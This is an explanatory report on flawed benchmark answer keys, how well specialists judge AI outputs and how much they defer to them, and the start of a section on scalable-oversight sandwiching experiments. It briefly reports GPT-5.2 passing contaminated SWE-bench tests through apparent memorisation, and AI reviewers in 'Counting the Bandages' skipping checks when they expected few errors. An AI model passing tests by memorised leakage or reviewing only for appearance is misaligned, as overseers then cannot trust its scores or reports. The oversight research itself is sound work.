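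If all 82 problems rejected every honest solution, no model could score above 83.6% without some inside knowledge. The best score at the time of the audit was 80.9%. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. OpenAI takes this as a sign that the model had seen the original fixes or related material in training. In one case, the tests required a parameter named `edit_only` that the description didn't explicitly call for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the possibility that a later version of the software might have added it. A pass on a problem with a faulty key can therefore be evidence of memorization instead of skill.

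OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommends that other developers do the same. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations, labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

### TheoPhysEval

Specialists had much better conditions for writing a correct key in *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), a set of 50 research problems in theoretical physics. Chandra and colleagues asked leading physicists for unpublished problems with answers that are easy to verify but hard to guess. Many contributors adapted a calculation from one of their own recent papers, so they chose the topic and it fell within their specialty. One contributor needed about a day to produce a single answer. Chandra and colleagues converted the answers into numbers so that a computer could mark them. They also kept problems that AI could solve, so their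 selection didn't raise the share of wrong keys the way the selection for Humanity's Last Exam did.

Even so, some of the physicists' answers were wrong. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, at first appeared to have failed several problems. Chandra and colleagues re-examined these cases and consulted the physicists who had contributed the problems. The physicists found and corrected subtle errors in their own solutions, and in each of these cases Astra's answer was right. Its final score was 49 out of 50.

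"Several" is vague, but even three wrong answers would be 6% of the key, and leaving them in place would have lowered Astra's score from 98% to 92%. People who grade AI outputs for a living typically have minutes rather than a day, and they rarely choose the topic, so they probably make at least as many mistakes.

The one problem that Astra still failed, which no other model solved either, gives a curve and asks for an equation that produces it. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that the solution depends on some play on the question's terms. They also found two problems that didn't fully specify which conventions to use, and they adjusted the key to accept the models' choices.

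This audit also examined failures, and Chandra and colleagues don't report a similar check of the problems where Astra's answer matched the key. If a physicist and Astra made the same mistake, the match would count as a success and nobody would have a reason to look again. Shared mistakes are probably rare when the answer is a long decimal number, but they are possible, especially since some contributors had used AI tools to solve their own problems. The 98% could therefore be slightly too high.

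The errors in the key were found only because Astra correctly answered problems that the physicists had gotten wrong. A weak model's answers also differ from the key, but usually because the model is wrong, so checking each difference would waste a lot of the specialists' time. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, another model tested, solved 27 of the 50 problems. Someone checking the other 23 would have found mostly the model's own mistakes.

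Chandra and colleagues suggest that faulty marking may also explain some of the lower scores on other physics benchmarks. They consider their own problems more advanced on average, yet models score higher on them.

### Why wrong keys matter more for better models

The number of wrong answers in a key stays the same while models improve, so they account for a growing share of the remaining failures. The table assumes a benchmark of 1,000 questions with 50 wrong keys, and models that never happen to give the same wrong answer as the key:

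| Accuracy where the key is right | Score | Failures that are the model's | Failures that are the key's | Key's share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 475 | 50 | 10% |
| 80% | 76.0% | 190 | 50 | 21% |
| 90% | 85.5% | 95 | 50 | 34% |
| 98% | 93.1% | 19 | 50 | 72% |
| 100% | 95.0% | 0 | 50 | 100% |

An answer key that is 95% correct is good enough for a mediocre model, because almost all of the model's marked failures are real and a developer can learn from them. Once a model is right about 95% of the time, half of its marked failures come from errors in the key. A perfect model would score 95%, and all of its marked failures would be the specialists' mistakes.

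Wrong keys do less harm to comparisons between models, as long as they lower every model's score by about the same amount, which isn't guaranteed. Suppose 50 of 1,000 keys are wrong, and model A is right on 98% of the other questions and model B on 96%. If neither model's answers match any of the wrong keys, A scores 93.1% and B scores 91.2%, so the better model still ranks higher. But if B has learned the specialists' misconceptions and gives the key's wrong answer on 25 of the 50 questions, those mistakes are marked correct, and B's score rises to 93.7%, above A's.

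Errors in the key can do more damage if developers use it for training, because training then rewards the model for repeating the specialist's mistake instead of giving the right answer. A better model is more likely to find the right answer, so it is also more likely to miss the reward on these questions.

Specialists can find wrong keys with the least work by rechecking the questions that a strong model failed. In the table's 98% row, they would need to check only 69 questions to find all 50 wrong keys. But this method misses any wrong key that gave the model credit for a wrong answer. To estimate how many keys are wrong overall, specialists also need to check a random sample, including questions that the model appeared to get right. This is slow when errors are uncommon. If they check 100 random questions and find five wrong keys, the true rate could be from about 2% to 11%.

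## Specialists who state how sure they are

Rechecking an answer key would take far less work if the specialists who wrote it had marked the answers they doubted. But this helps, for keys or grades, only if specialists tend to doubt the verdicts they get wrong. To test this, researchers need specialists to state their confidence in each verdict, and must later learn which verdicts were right.

Very few studies from 2025 or 2026, if any, seem to have asked specialists whether a model's answers were correct, recorded their confidence in each verdict and then checked the verdicts against a known truth. The evidence comes instead from specialists doing related tasks, such as diagnosing patients and predicting the results of experiments.

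### Confidence ratings on related tasks

The closest study asked specialists to judge who wrote a text rather than whether it was correct. In *Confidence without consensus* (Hack, Resnik and colleagues, 2026), eight urologists read 60 abstracts of urology papers. Fifteen were the published abstracts, and three AI models had written the other 45 from the same papers. The urologists judged whether a human or an AI had written each one and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They correctly identified 49.3% of the AI abstracts and 62.4% of the human ones, and their confident verdicts were not significantly more likely to be right than their less confident ones (p = 0.749).

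The eight urologists could barely tell AI-written abstracts from human-written ones, so a well-calibrated reader would have reported low confidence almost every time. Medical training doesn't teach people to spot AI writing, and only one of the eight was an attending, a fully trained senior doctor.

In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) asked 48 journal editors and editorial board members in management research to sort short research pitches into four tiers of quality. The panel's majority verdict was right 41.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The correlation between editors' confidence and correctness was only 0.056, which could easily be due to chance.

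A judgment counted as right if it matched the tier of the journal that had published the paper, which Gong and colleagues call a proxy for quality. The pitches left out methods and results, which presumably affect where a paper is published. An editor could therefore have good reason to be confident that an idea was good and still get the tier wrong.

Both studies used a five-point confidence scale. Such a scale can show whether confident verdicts are right more often, but not whether a specialist is well calibrated, because nobody has defined how often a verdict rated 4 should be right. Specialists have to give probabilities for their calibration to be measured.

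### Radiologists with and without an AI prediction

In an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists used a slider to give the probability that each condition was present, and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. They were diagnosing rather than grading, but they saw an AI's prediction for some of the readings, so the experiment shows how specialists combine an AI's prediction with their own judgment.

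The AI was CheXpert, an academic system from 2019 that had learned from about 224,000 chest X-rays. It gave a probability for each condition and used only the image. The radiologists worked with the X-ray alone, with the patient's clinical history added, with the AI's prediction added, or with both. The experiment had three versions:

- 159 radiologists read 60 patients each, 15 with each set of information, and never saw the same patient twice.
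- 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients with all four sets of information, leaving at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget their earlier answers.
- 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the AI's prediction and then read them again with it.

The second and third versions show how one radiologist's estimate for one patient changes when the AI's prediction is available.

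The correct diagnoses were hard to establish because many chest conditions have no definitive test, and doctors order the tests that do exist mainly for patients they already suspect are ill. Agarwal and colleagues therefore had five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital, read all 324 cases with the clinical history. They measured accuracy as agreement with this panel, counting a condition as present if the five gave it an average probability above 50%.

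How the AI compared with the radiologists depended on which panel set the standard. By the Mount Sinai standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the researchers instead used the average reading of the other participants who had the clinical history, the AI was more accurate than 43%. Their main results on how radiologists used the AI were similar with either standard.

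Seeing the AI's prediction shrank the average gap between it and the radiologists' estimates by 18.3%, but didn't make the estimates more accurate on average. Seeing the patient's clinical history did help, reducing the average error by 4.0%. The AI's prediction improved accuracy when it gave a condition a very low probability, but reduced it when the prediction was uncertain.

It also helped radiologists who had been unsure and harmed those who had been confident that a condition was absent. Some of this pattern may be regression to the mean. A very low estimate is sometimes low by chance, so a second reading will tend to be higher, and since most of the conditions were absent, a higher estimate usually counts as worse. Sorting the cases by the AI's confidence avoids this problem.

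### One X-ray counted twice

Extra information shouldn't make people less accurate on average if they use it correctly. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight and treated it as independent of their own reading, even though both came from the same image.

Suppose 20% of patients have a condition, so the odds are 1 to 4. A certain shadow on the X-ray is four times as common in patients with the condition as in those without it. A radiologist who sees the shadow should multiply the odds by four, which makes them 1 to 1, a probability of 50%.

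The AI then flags the same patient, and its flags are also four times as common in patients with the condition as in patients without it. If the AI has found something unrelated to the shadow, the radiologist should multiply the odds by four again, to 4 to 1, or 80%. But if the AI flagged the patient only because of the same shadow, the probability should stay at 50%, because moving to 80% would count the shadow twice.

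The radiologists didn't move that far, because they also underweighted the AI. The researchers estimated the weights by fitting this equation:

log-odds with AI = 0.26 × log of the AI's evidence + 0.88 × log-odds without AI

The AI's evidence is the number by which its prediction, taken alone, multiplies the odds. Both weights should be 1 if the two sources are independent. In the example, the radiologist's own log-odds are 0 and the AI's evidence is 4, so the result is 0.26 × log 4 = 0.36, or a probability of 59%:

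| | Correct estimate | Estimate with the fitted weights |
|---|---|---|
| AI reacted to the same shadow | 50% | 59% |
| AI found separate evidence | 80% | 59% |

The radiologist gives the same answer in both situations, which is 9 points too high in one and 21 points too low in the other. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would reduce the second error but increase the first.

A radiologist who ignores the overlap can even adjust an estimate in the wrong direction. The two main conditions in the experiment were present in about 15% of cases, so an AI prediction of 30% looks like evidence that a condition is present. But a radiologist who has already seen a suspicious shadow might take the same 30% as a sign that the shadow is less worrying than it looks. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that in 22.5% of assessments, accounting for the overlap reversed the direction in which the AI's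 prediction should have moved the radiologist's estimate. Radiologists became less accurate in those cases when they saw the prediction.

These weights describe the group as a whole. Individual radiologists varied, and 48% of them did better with the AI.

### The radiologists' own calibration

The weight of 0.88 comes from comparing radiologists' estimates with their own earlier ones, so it could be close to 1 even if the earlier estimates were badly overconfident. Agarwal and colleagues checked for this by correcting each radiologist's probabilities to match how often the conditions were present, and found similar patterns.

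Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, measured the calibration of the same 227 radiologists by comparing each one's average confidence with how often they were right, across all their readings without AI. A radiologist who gives a condition a 10% chance is 90% confident that it is absent. Among radiologists with similar accuracy, those with a smaller gap between confidence and accuracy gained more from the AI. A gap one standard deviation smaller was associated with an extra gain of 0.49 percentage points, almost as large as the average gain of 0.52 points.

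This suggests that people who know how reliable they are also know better when to take advice, but the evidence is fragile. The association was no longer statistically significant when Martin gave every radiologist equal weight (p = 0.054) or analysed either of the first two versions of the experiment alone.

Average confidence is also a crude test of calibration. Suppose a grader reports 80% confidence in every verdict, and is right on 95% of the easy outputs and 61% of the hard ones. With equal numbers of each, the grader is right 78% of the time, only two points below the stated confidence. But the grader is underconfident on the easy outputs and badly overconfident on the hard ones, where a second opinion would be most useful. Martin also tried a measure that compares stated probabilities with outcomes in ten separate ranges, which can catch some errors that the average hides. Calibration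 was not significantly associated with gains from AI on that measure either (p = 0.24).

Most of the radiologists' verdicts were probably easy, because the conditions covered by the AI were present in only about 4% of cases. Someone who called every condition absent would have been right about 96% of the time, compared with 90% for the radiologists without AI. Radiologists have good reason not to do that, since missing a disease is usually worse than raising a false alarm. Because so few cases involved a condition, a radiologist could have a small average gap and still be poorly calibrated on the cases where one was present.

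### Overconfident fact-checkers

A person can underuse an AI's prediction because they trust the AI too little or because they trust themselves too much. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) tried to separate these causes in an online experiment. Untrained members of the public, not specialists, judged whether statements were true or false, sometimes after seeing a probability estimate from GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. The correct answers came from a public database.

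When GPT-4o was confident, the participants would have been right more often by simply following it. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky attribute nearly all of this underuse to overconfidence. The participants responded about as much as they should have to the AI's prediction, but far too strongly to their own information. Overconfidence didn't necessarily cause most of their mistakes, however. The researchers estimate that at least 7.7% of wrong verdicts came from combining the information badly. Many of the others presumably came from not having enough information.

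The two kinds of error can lead to the same wrong judgement. Suppose a fact-checker's own information favours "true" by 3 to 1 and the AI's separate evidence favours "false" by 4 to 1. Starting from even odds, the correct odds are 3 to 4, or a 43% chance that the statement is true. Someone who treats their own information as if it were 9 to 1 ends up at 69%, and someone who uses the radiologists' weights ends up at 65%. Both judge the statement more likely true than false, but the first needs to learn about their own mistakes, while the second needs to learn how good the AI is.

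The experiments differ in too many ways to show that specialists are less overconfident than the public. They used different tasks and different kinds of AI, and the fact-checkers' answers could be judged against a firmer standard of truth.

### Recognizing hard questions

A specialist who is often wrong can still be useful if they recognize which questions are beyond them, but physicians don't always do so. In a 2013 study by Meyer and colleagues, physicians diagnosed written cases. Their confidence barely fell as the cases got harder, even though they were right much less often.

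Scientists were much better at telling when they were likely to be right in Sehwag, Lau and colleagues' *SciPredict*, a benchmark of 405 questions about the results of recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. Specialists in the relevant subfields predicted the results correctly only about 20% of the time. They also rated how feasible it was to answer each question without running the experiment, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very feasible). Their accuracy rose from about 5% on the questions they rated lowest to about 80% on those they rated highest. The AI models' overall accuracy was similar to the specialists', but it was about 20% even on the questions the models rated most feasible.

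Sehwag and colleagues describe the specialists as strongly calibrated, but the ratings show only that they could sort questions by difficulty, since a rating of 5 doesn't correspond to any particular probability. The jump in accuracy from 5% to 80% also comes from ratings of the questions, not from the specialists' confidence in their own answers, although more confident answers were right more often too. If accuracy was at least 5% in every category and 20% overall, the category with 80% accuracy held at most a fifth of the answers.

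Still, this is the best evidence here that specialists can know their limits. They may have done better than Meyer's physicians because the researchers asked them directly whether the question was answerable, which may prompt people to think about what they don't know. Another possible reason is that experimental scientists regularly find out that their predictions were wrong.

### What feedback does

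Quick and clear feedback can improve calibration, at least on a simple task. In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of short texts, one by a human and one by GPT-4o. The participants tried to pick the human text and said how confident they were. Some learned after each pair whether they had been right, while the others found out only at the end.

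Immediate feedback improved accuracy and the match between confidence and accuracy, even though each person saw only 17 pairs plus three attention checks. Participants who got no feedback made the most mistakes when they felt most confident. The participants weren't specialists, however, and Milička and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which immediate feedback didn't make people better at spotting AI text.

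Feedback in professional work is usually slower and less complete. If a radiologist wrongly rules out a condition, the patient may never have the test that would reveal the mistake. Familiarity with an AI system can still change how specialists respond to it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as their hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. At first they rejected 30% of the clots it flagged, but by the second year only 12%. The rejection rate alone doesn't show whether they had learned how often the AI was right or had become less willing to challenge it.

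People who grade AI outputs rarely find out what happened to the patient or the contract. Any feedback they get is more likely to come from other graders or from an answer key, and feedback from a key teaches them to predict the key rather than the truth. Suppose 15% of the answers in a key are wrong, roughly the share that specialists disputed in Humanity's Last Exam. A grader who is always right will match the key 85% of the time and learn to report 85% confidence, while a grader who shares all of the key's mistakes will learn to report 100%.

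### From diagnosis to grading

Counting the same evidence twice is probably a problem in grading too. A pharmacologist who remembers a dose from a textbook may treat the same dose in a model's answer as confirmation. But the model may well have learned the dose from that textbook, and if the textbook is out of date, both are wrong. The same problem arises when a specialist and an automated grader both approve a legal memo because it is long.

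The radiologists underweighted CheXpert, but it is less clear that specialists would do the same with a language model. A language model gives a fluent explanation, which may be much more persuasive than the number CheXpert gave. Agarwal and colleagues caution that their conclusions may not apply to generative AI.

Calibration also requires a right answer. When the three psychiatrists disagreed about how a chatbot should describe its role, they had no settled fact to be 80% sure of. Researchers could ask each one to predict what most psychiatrists would say, and check that prediction, but this would measure only how well they know their colleagues' opinions.

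Where there is a right answer, both experiments suggest that showing people the AI's verdict adds little. For the radiologists, the best policy assigned most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who hadn't seen its prediction. For the fact-checkers, the best policy let the AI decide when it was confident and gave people the rest, and showing them the AI's prediction made almost no difference. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky also estimated that if GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model from 2026, replaced GPT-4o, people would still handle some of the statements but would barely improve accuracy.

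A company with an automated grader could therefore hide the grader's verdict until the specialist has recorded a probability, then combine the two with a formula that accounts for their overlap. When Agarwal and colleagues did something similar for the X-rays, the combination had an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone. The improvement may be slightly exaggerated, because they appear to have fitted the formula to the same cases they used to measure it. To fit a formula for grading, a company would first need outputs it already knows to be right or wrong.

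## Teachers checking marks proposed by an AI system

Researchers can plant errors themselves, so they know which outputs are wrong, and then count how many of the errors specialists correct. They can also use planted errors to test for deference, which means accepting an answer because a model gave it. To do this, they show everyone the same error but tell only some people that an AI system made it.

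In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek schoolteachers to mark student work in their own subject. The work came with a proposed mark that was plainly wrong.

### One exercise, four versions

Suppose a mathematics teacher taking the survey sees an exercise, a student's five-part answer, and a list of which parts are right. Four parts are right, and each part is worth two points, so the fair mark is 8 out of 10. The teacher also sees a proposed mark of 5, which comes from either a colleague or an AI grading system, depending on the version of the survey. The teacher then enters a mark from 0 to 10.

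In the other two versions, only one part is right, so the fair mark is 2 and the same proposed mark of 5 is three points too high instead of three points too low. A computer randomly assigned each teacher to one of the four versions, and each teacher marked only one exercise this way.

Goulas and colleagues measured the "grading fairness gap", which is the distance between the teacher's mark and the fair mark, ignoring direction. If the fair mark is 8, a teacher who gives 7 has a gap of 1, and so does a teacher who gives 9. A teacher who leaves the 5 in place has a gap of 3. These were the average gaps:

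| Proposed mark of 5 | Fair mark | Colleague's proposal | AI's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 |

The teachers left a surprisingly large gap in all four versions, considering that the list practically gave them the answer. Most of the gap has nothing to do with AI, since it was also there when the proposal came from a colleague. We also don't know how much of it came from seeing a proposal, because every teacher saw one. Many teachers may simply dislike giving a student 2 out of 10. In *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025) registered a follow-up trial that includes teachers who see no proposed mark, which would show how much of the gap comes from seeing one.

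The study's best-known result is that the gap for harsh marks was 22% larger with the AI label. This figure comes from a regression that adjusts for subject, county, age, education and other characteristics, and puts the difference at 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50). The unadjusted difference in the table is 0.20 points, or 14%. A computer assigned the labels at random, so adjustment shouldn't matter much, and I'd give the two figures equal weight.

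A difference of 0.30 points could arise because ten more teachers in every hundred left the 5 alone instead of changing it to 8, or because most teachers marked slightly lower. *AI blind spot*, an article from Monash Business School, part of Megalokonomou's university, describes the teachers as less likely to correct a harsh AI mark. But the gap measures how far marks were from fair, so it doesn't show how many teachers made a correction.

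The AI label made no detectable difference for lenient marks. The estimate is −0.11 points, with an interval from −0.63 to 0.41, so an effect as large as the one for harsh marks is still possible. Goulas and colleagues report that the contrast between harsh and lenient marks is statistically significant when they analyse all the teachers together, but it is less clear that they planned to test this contrast. The public part of the study's registration, *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations* (Goulas and Megalokonomou, 2024), describes two groups of 300 teachers, one for each label, and doesn't mention harsh or lenient errors.

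### Which teachers deferred most

The AI label widened the gap for harsh marks by 0.46 points among teachers under 51, 0.44 among those with a master's degree or doctorate, 0.49 among those who rated their own technological skills highly, and 0.53 among humanities teachers. The effect was small and could have been zero among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, those who rated their technological skills lower, and science and mathematics teachers.

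These comparisons are weak because an effect can be statistically significant in one group and not in another even if the two groups barely differ. Goulas and colleagues warn that some of the confidence intervals overlap. The groups also share members, since young teachers are probably more likely to feel confident with technology. The results don't support the idea that better-educated or more technologically confident specialists are safer reviewers, but they are only weak evidence that such specialists are worse.

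Years of teaching experience made no significant difference. Experience did help in an older planted-error test by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion while seeing suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

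One likely reason for the contrast is that people get better at reading mammograms with practice, whereas anyone can count four correct answers out of five. Subject expertise can protect a reviewer from a wrong suggestion only if spotting the error requires that expertise.

### Why harsh AI marks fared better than harsh human ones

Goulas and colleagues think teachers took strictness as a sign of competence. After entering their mark, teachers rated the original grader on ability, responsibility, fairness, good intentions and how understandable the mark was. The researchers then estimated how much of the AI label's effect passed through each rating. Ability accounted for 73% of the effect on harsh marks and responsibility for 47%. (The two add up to more than 100% because the researchers estimated them separately, and teachers who gave a high rating on one quality tended to give high ratings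 on the others.)

This explanation doesn't fit the ratings very well, because teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both the harsh and the lenient versions. The 73% is the product of the AI label's effect on perceived ability and the effect of perceived ability on the gap. If the label lowered perceived ability, the product can be positive only if teachers who thought the grader more able left a smaller gap, which is the opposite of the explanation. Goulas and colleagues also write that the AI label was associated with higher perceived competence, but this could be true only if adjusting for other characteristics reversed the difference.

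Teachers rated a harsh colleague lower than a lenient one, but rated the AI about the same either way. So they may have been especially willing to overrule a colleague who seemed unfair to a student, rather than especially willing to trust a machine. The study can't separate these explanations because no teacher saw a proposed mark without a label. Teachers also gave their ratings after marking, so some may have been justifying the marks they had just given.

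Teachers' general opinions of AI don't explain the result either. On a scale from −5 to 5, they averaged −1.03 on willingness to let AI grade and −1.33 on whether this was ethical. Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026) that distrust had not made the teachers more vigilant (*Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*).

An AI label can also make specialists give evidence less weight. In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) gave 372 Danish family doctors written cases of possible urinary tract infection, and then a piece of diagnostic evidence. Some doctors learned that the evidence was an AI prediction, and others that it was the result of a dipstick, a common urine test. The evidence was equally accurate either way, but doctors changed their estimates 41% less when it came from the AI. The radiologists whom Agarwal and colleagues studied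 also gave an AI's predictions too little weight.

How much people trust an AI's advice probably depends partly on the alternative. Doctors have used dipsticks for years and know roughly how far to trust them, but people have little reason to trust an unexplained 5 out of 10 from a colleague they don't know. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians rated advice more highly when it appeared to come from an AI than from a human radiologist. All of that advice was correct, so following it did no harm.

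### Reviewing an AI's ratings of teaching videos

The teachers in Greece each saw a single error. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) mixed planted errors with correct outputs, so their experiment also shows how often specialists reject correct ones. EduPanel is an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy, visual design and pacing.

Dong and colleagues recruited 12 reviewers from universities in Taiwan to score videos that taught physics, biology, mathematics and computer science. All had a degree and teaching experience, but they weren't necessarily specialists in those subjects. They first scored 12 videos on ten qualities without help. They then saw EduPanel's score and reasoning for each, rated their agreement from 1 to 5, and could revise their own score.

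The researchers warned the reviewers that the AI could be wrong, but not that some of its scores were deliberate errors. Each planted score was at least two points away from the one EduPanel had really given. After removing doubtful cases, Dong and colleagues compared 26 planted errors with 80 scores that were within a point of their reference score. They counted an output as flagged if a reviewer rated their agreement with it at 1 or 2:

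| | Planted errors | Correct outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments by the 12 reviewers | 312 | 960 |
| Flagged | 44% | 10% |
| Reviewer revised own score | 21% | 17% |

On a scale from 1 to 5, reviewers flagged 29% of the two-point errors, 41% of the three-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors. A four-point error means giving the lowest score to a video that deserved the highest, or the reverse.

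Even with a false-alarm rate of 10%, most flags can be wrong if errors are rare. About a quarter of the outputs in this comparison were wrong, so roughly 59% of the flags were justified. If an AI instead got 50 of 1,000 scores wrong, reviewers with the same detection and false-alarm rates would flag 22 of the 50 errors and 95 of the 950 correct scores. Only 19% of their flags would be justified, so anyone following them up would spend most of their time on correct scores.

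The reviewers caught 51% of the scores that were too generous and 40% of those that were too harsh. The difference could be chance, because the test included only nine overly generous scores. If it is real, it may add to the evidence that people hesitate to overrule a harsh AI, although the Greek teachers ended up closer to the fair mark when the AI was harsh than when it was lenient.

One researcher set the reference scores after seeing EduPanel's comments, which could have biased them towards the AI. But when Dong and colleagues set the scores in four other ways, the reviewers' ability to tell planted errors from correct outputs barely changed.

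### Noticing, judging and changing

To correct an error, a reviewer has to notice that a mark looks wrong, judge that it is an error rather than a reasonable difference of opinion, and change it. A specialist can fail at any of these steps, and each failure needs a different remedy.

People don't notice errors in things they haven't checked. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) shows this in an experiment where the reviewers appear to have been AI models. When the reviewers believed that 3% of the briefs contained a wrong figure (the true rate was 30%), they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews. Reviewers who looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure always corrected it, so they missed errors only when they hadn't looked up the relevant line.

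Reviewers can also miss an error because they don't know enough about the subject. One of the biology videos places the copying of DNA in the first stage of meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, but it happens before meiosis begins. All 12 of Dong and colleagues' reviewers accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they didn't know enough to judge. EduPanel caught the mistake. A biologist might have caught it too, but more reviewers with the same background wouldn't have.

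The Greek teachers can hardly have missed much, because the mark of 5 appeared beside four correct answers out of five. Some may not have considered the mark an error, perhaps because they assumed that the wrong part was the most important one. Others may have known that the mark was wrong but not changed it enough, as a teacher who gave 6 or 7 seems to have done. The average gap can't distinguish these cases, but the number of teachers who gave each mark would help.

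EduPanel's reviewers stated whether they agreed with the AI's scores separately from revising their own, so their judgments are easier to distinguish from their revisions. Dong and colleagues correctly conclude that specialists often recognize a bad output without changing their own rating, but this usually isn't a failure. The reviewers had given their own scores before they saw the AI's, so a reviewer who rejected a planted score and kept their own did the right thing.

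A revision is harmful if it moves a score towards the planted error. Dong and colleagues report that 17% of revised scores on planted errors did this, which would be about 11 of the 312 scores. However, they compare this figure with a share of *all* scores. If the 17% is also a share of all scores, about 53 scores moved the wrong way, which is most of the revisions.

The roughly 163 revisions on correct outputs are also oddly concentrated, all falling on about 15 of the 80 outputs. The twelve reviewers gave only 180 scores on those 15 outputs, so they must have revised about nine in ten of those scores and none of their scores on the other correct outputs. Twelve people deciding separately would be unlikely to produce that pattern, so the revision rates may be a poor guide to how an individual specialist behaves.

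The task's setup determines which score is final if the reviewer does nothing. In Dong and colleagues' experiment, the reviewer's own score stands, but in a school where the AI's mark goes on the report card unless a teacher overrides it, the AI's mark stands, including any error.

### One exercise and daily work

The teachers in Goulas and colleagues' study took a median of about seven minutes to complete the whole survey, and each completed survey earned a charity 50 cents. Their answers did not affect any student's grades. A teacher who has to explain a mark to a parent might check it more carefully, while one with 100 papers to return by Monday might not check it at all. Goulas and colleagues accept that ambiguity, time pressure and fatigue could increase or reduce reliance on AI.

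One exercise per teacher is enough to estimate the label's average effect, because the teachers with each label were otherwise similar. But it can't show whether some teachers always defer or many defer occasionally, and it gives teachers no chance to learn how often the AI is right, as they would after a term of using it. The follow-up trial gives each teacher several exercises and varies whether the AI's suggestion is correct, so it can test whether teachers follow correct suggestions more often than incorrect ones.

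Teachers could also get deliberate practice in evaluation. Monash Business School reports that the researchers are developing training that shows teachers, who already know the subject, how and when they are likely to misjudge an AI's work.

### Planted errors and real ones

The errors in both studies were probably easier to catch than many real ones. Goulas and colleagues report that their wrong marks resembled the mistakes GPT-4o made when they asked it to grade exercises. But the teachers had a list of which parts of the answer were right, which someone checking a real AI mark would usually have to work out first. Dong and colleagues excluded planted errors that a reviewer could identify only with knowledge from outside the video. This made the test fair to the reviewers but removed the errors that companies most need subject specialists to catch.

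Planted errors are also unusually common. Dong and colleagues originally altered 34 of 120 scores, more than a quarter. Errors that frequent give reviewers a reason to stay alert. If only one output in a hundred were wrong, reviewers might stop looking, much as those in *Counting the Bandages* did when they expected few mistakes.

Researchers also tend to plant errors by adding something false, whereas real outputs often go wrong by leaving something out. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers and had AI systems look for them. Every system missed the same seven, all of which were omissions. People presumably also find omissions, such as a missing warning, hard to spot, since nothing on the page draws their attention to them. Neither the teachers nor the video reviewers had to find a planted omission.

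The obvious check is to compare planted errors with natural ones in the same experiment. *Counting the Bandages* describes a plan to do this, which failed because the AI writing the briefs made no natural errors in 140 attempts. Dong and colleagues already have six natural errors, which are unaltered EduPanel scores more than a point away from the reference. They left these scores out of the comparison, but they could still analyse the 72 judgments that their 12 reviewers made on them.

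## Non-specialists judging with help: the sandwiching experiments

The Greek teachers knew the subjects they were marking, but as AI models take on harder questions, fewer people know enough to check the answers. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of supervising a model that may know more than its supervisors. They can study it by giving non-specialists some help judging answers and seeing how close their verdicts come to the right ones.

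### Cotra's proposal

The researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed this kind of experiment in 2021. It became known as sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between those of two groups of people. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, describe the three roles:

- The non-specialists understand the task and want to do it well, but they lack some of the knowledge or skill it requires.
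- The model has most of that knowledge, but doesn't reliably use it to give good answers.
- The specialists can judge the answers themselves, and they check the result at the end.

In Cotra's example, people without medical training try to get a language model to give only sound medical advice. They can question the model, compare its answers or retrain it, but they can't ask a doctor or consult the medical literature. When they think they have succeeded, doctors check the model's advice. If the doctors find mistakes, the researchers change the method and try again. The aim is a method that works the first time on a new task, so that people could still use it when a model knows more than any doctor.

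Sandwiching assumes that the specialists' verdict is correct, and Bowman and colleagues describe that verdict as the upper limit on how good the supervision can be. The assumption is a strong one, given that the physicians who graded HealthBench answers disagreed on more than a fifth of the cases.

### The first experiment

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified sandwiching experiment at Anthropic, an AI company. They used existing answer keys in place of specialists, and participants could talk to the model but not retrain it. One task used MMLU, a set of four-option questions drawn largely from practice exams. Many of the questions require specialized knowledge. The other task used QuALITY, a set of questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes per question, too little time to read the story.

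| | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
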